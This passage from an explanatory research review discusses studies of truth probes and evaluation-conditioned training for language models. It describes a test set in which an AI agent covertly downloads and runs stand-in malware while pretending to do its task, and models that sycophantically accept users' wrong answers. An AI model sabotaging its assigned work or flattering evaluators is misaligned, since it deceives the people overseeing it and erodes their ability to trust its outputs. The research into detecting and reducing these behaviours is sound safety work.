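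The second dataset, LIAR, contains political statements, each labeled for whether it is factually correct and whether it is left-wing. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a method has to use the question in the prompt to determine which one to predict. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers agreed more with political leaning than with correctness. When it asked whether the statement was correct, the answers still tracked political leaning for every method except some of the ensembles, which combine many probes.

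A similar test used comments from a news site. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked whether the comment was toxic about as well as, or better than, whether it was explicit.

The easy-trained probe had these failures too, so training it on correctly labeled statements about numbers did not reliably teach it to track the truth of political statements. But the result on LIAR is weaker evidence about truth than the result with the professor. The model had only 8 billion parameters and may not have known whether many of the political statements were correct, but it could judge their political leaning from the wording.

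### Training sets without malicious examples

A developer who wants to detect sabotage will probably have many examples of safe behavior and few or none of sabotage. To simulate this situation, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands. In the malicious sequences, an AI agent downloads and runs a harmless stand-in for malware while pretending to do its assigned task. In the unlabeled training set, 50, 99 or 100 percent of the sequences were safe.

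When 99 or 100 percent of the sequences were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, although its training data contained no commands. The imbalance could not affect the probe because it did not use the unlabeled sequences. This is one of the most striking results supporting the optimistic reading.

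With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe reached only 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 with a balanced training set. Training on easy labels may therefore work only if the model represents truth in much the same way for numbers and commands, which fits the finding that truth probes transfer better in larger models. But even the 0.87 result doesn't show whether the predictor is truthful or reports what a security expert would say, because experts can recognize these attacks.

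Imbalance only partly explains the unsupervised methods' low scores. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, that performance was already low with balanced training sets because features such as answer length were more salient.

When every arithmetic solution in the training set was wrong, every text calling its solution correct was false and every text calling it incorrect was true. Subtracting each group's average should therefore have removed the information about truth as well as the information about the last word. But CCS and PCA did at least as well as with a balanced set. When every solution was right, they did significantly worse, as expected. Canavan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

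### Questions without an answer

Canavan and colleagues also mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give correct solutions a high truth score, incorrect ones a low score, and opinions a score in between. They measured the relative confidence of a method as

R = ½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*)

where Var is the variance, *G* the scores on arithmetic solutions, and *X* an equal mixture of scores on arithmetic and politics. If both sets have the same average and the same spread, R is 50 percent. If the political scores spread only half as widely, R is 80 percent, and if they are all identical and at the arithmetic average, it is 100 percent.

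No unsupervised or easy-trained method reached 60 percent, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the arithmetic. CCS failed by separating arithmetic from politics, though few pairs of real tasks would be so easy to tell apart. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal opinions as correct. Its answers matched one group's views on questions that had no factual answer, and a developer who saw only its confident scores would not have known.

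### Combining many probes with easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested two ways to improve on these methods. The first was to combine many probes in an ensemble. If political leaning is the most prominent feature of a dataset, truth may still be the second or third, so a developer could keep many candidate directions and use easy labels to choose among them. One ensemble weights each probe by e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), using its AUROC on the easy questions, so a probe that scores 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 0.6. Another ensemble uses no labels and reverses any probe that disagrees with the rest on most questions. The second way was to train single probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on hard questions and the ordinary loss on easy ones.

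Ensembles of PCA directions avoided the political distraction on LIAR but not the toxicity distraction in the news comments, and no combination worked reliably on all the datasets. The weighting can favor truth over a rival feature only if the rival does worse on the easy questions. Political leaning should do badly on statements about which of two numbers is larger, but a competent person's opinion would do as well as truth, so the weighting could not favor truth over it.

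The stress tests could overstate or understate how well these methods work. They helped the unsupervised probes by using correct labels to choose which direction meant "true". Canavan and colleagues tested only prompts and probes, not fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so the results do not show how a model trained on easy examples, like those of Hase and colleagues, would handle the same distractions. The models were also small by 2026 standards and could not reason step by step. Such reasoning would help with an arithmetic solution even when a professor endorses the wrong one.

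### Telling the model who is judging

Developers usually know something about how their labelers go wrong, even when they can't correct the mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, put this knowledge into the prompt by adding a description of the evaluator to each training example. The model trains on answers that suit a range of evaluators and learns how the answers depend on the description. When the model is in use, the developer describes an ideal evaluator who never appeared in training.

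This could remove a disadvantage of the truthful predictor. When labelers share a false belief, ordinary training rewards the model for repeating it. If the description identifies which labelers hold the belief, the model can fit their labels without giving the same answer to everyone else.

In the first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts with descriptions attached. Each text was written from one of four perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked the model to write for an unbiased evaluator and gave it 1,350 pairs of prompts that took opposite sides of a question. It treated both sides equally in 64.8 percent of the pairs, compared with 49.8 percent when it was trained on the same texts without descriptions and 49.4 percent when the descriptions were shuffled. The original model, given the same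 request, treated both sides equally in 82.0 percent. The descriptions therefore prevented part of the damage done by biased training, but the trained model was still less even-handed than the original. Because a Claude model did the grading and a related model wrote the training texts, Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effect.

In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether a user had correctly added two one-digit numbers. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, which was between 0.5 and 1.5 in training.

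| User's sum | Reward for "You are correct" | Reward for "You are incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

The prompt gave *s* as a percentage, from 33 for the strictest training evaluator to 100 for the most suggestible. After training, Harris and colleagues set it to 0. The model then accepted 21.6 percent of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9 percent after training without descriptions, and its average accuracy was 73.8 percent instead of 51.5. The model learned to use the description in six of the nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three.

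Neither experiment requires the model to go far beyond the evaluators it has seen. An unbiased perspective lies between the progressive and conservative ones. In the arithmetic task, correcting a wrong sum earns more than accepting it whenever *s* is below 1, which corresponds to descriptions below 67 percent. Correction therefore earned more in about half of the training examples with wrong sums, and the model only had to continue doing what worked with the stricter evaluators. Without descriptions, accepting a wrong sum earned an average of 1, the same as correcting it, so training did not favor either behavior in the comparison model.

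Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model given a description of an ideal evaluator might instead find the closest real evaluator it knows about and answer as that evaluator would. They reply that even an imperfect description is useful to the model because it contains some information about the evaluator. They also expect developers to find it easier to describe their feedback accurately than to give accurate feedback.

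Even a model that takes the description seriously might not become a truthful predictor, because the method explicitly trains it to predict what suits a given evaluator. It might learn to satisfy someone like the Alignment Research Center's imaginary evaluator 15, who is more careful than anyone in the training data but still fallible. Suppose the training evaluators for questions about lightning range from meteorologists to people who believe the popular saying. A model asked to satisfy an evaluator who is never wrong could give the answer its own knowledge implies, or it could imagine a better meteorologist and repeat any mistake that meteorologists share. The experiments cannot show which it would do, because a strict evaluator of one-digit sums makes no mistakes and political even-handedness has no true answer to compare with.
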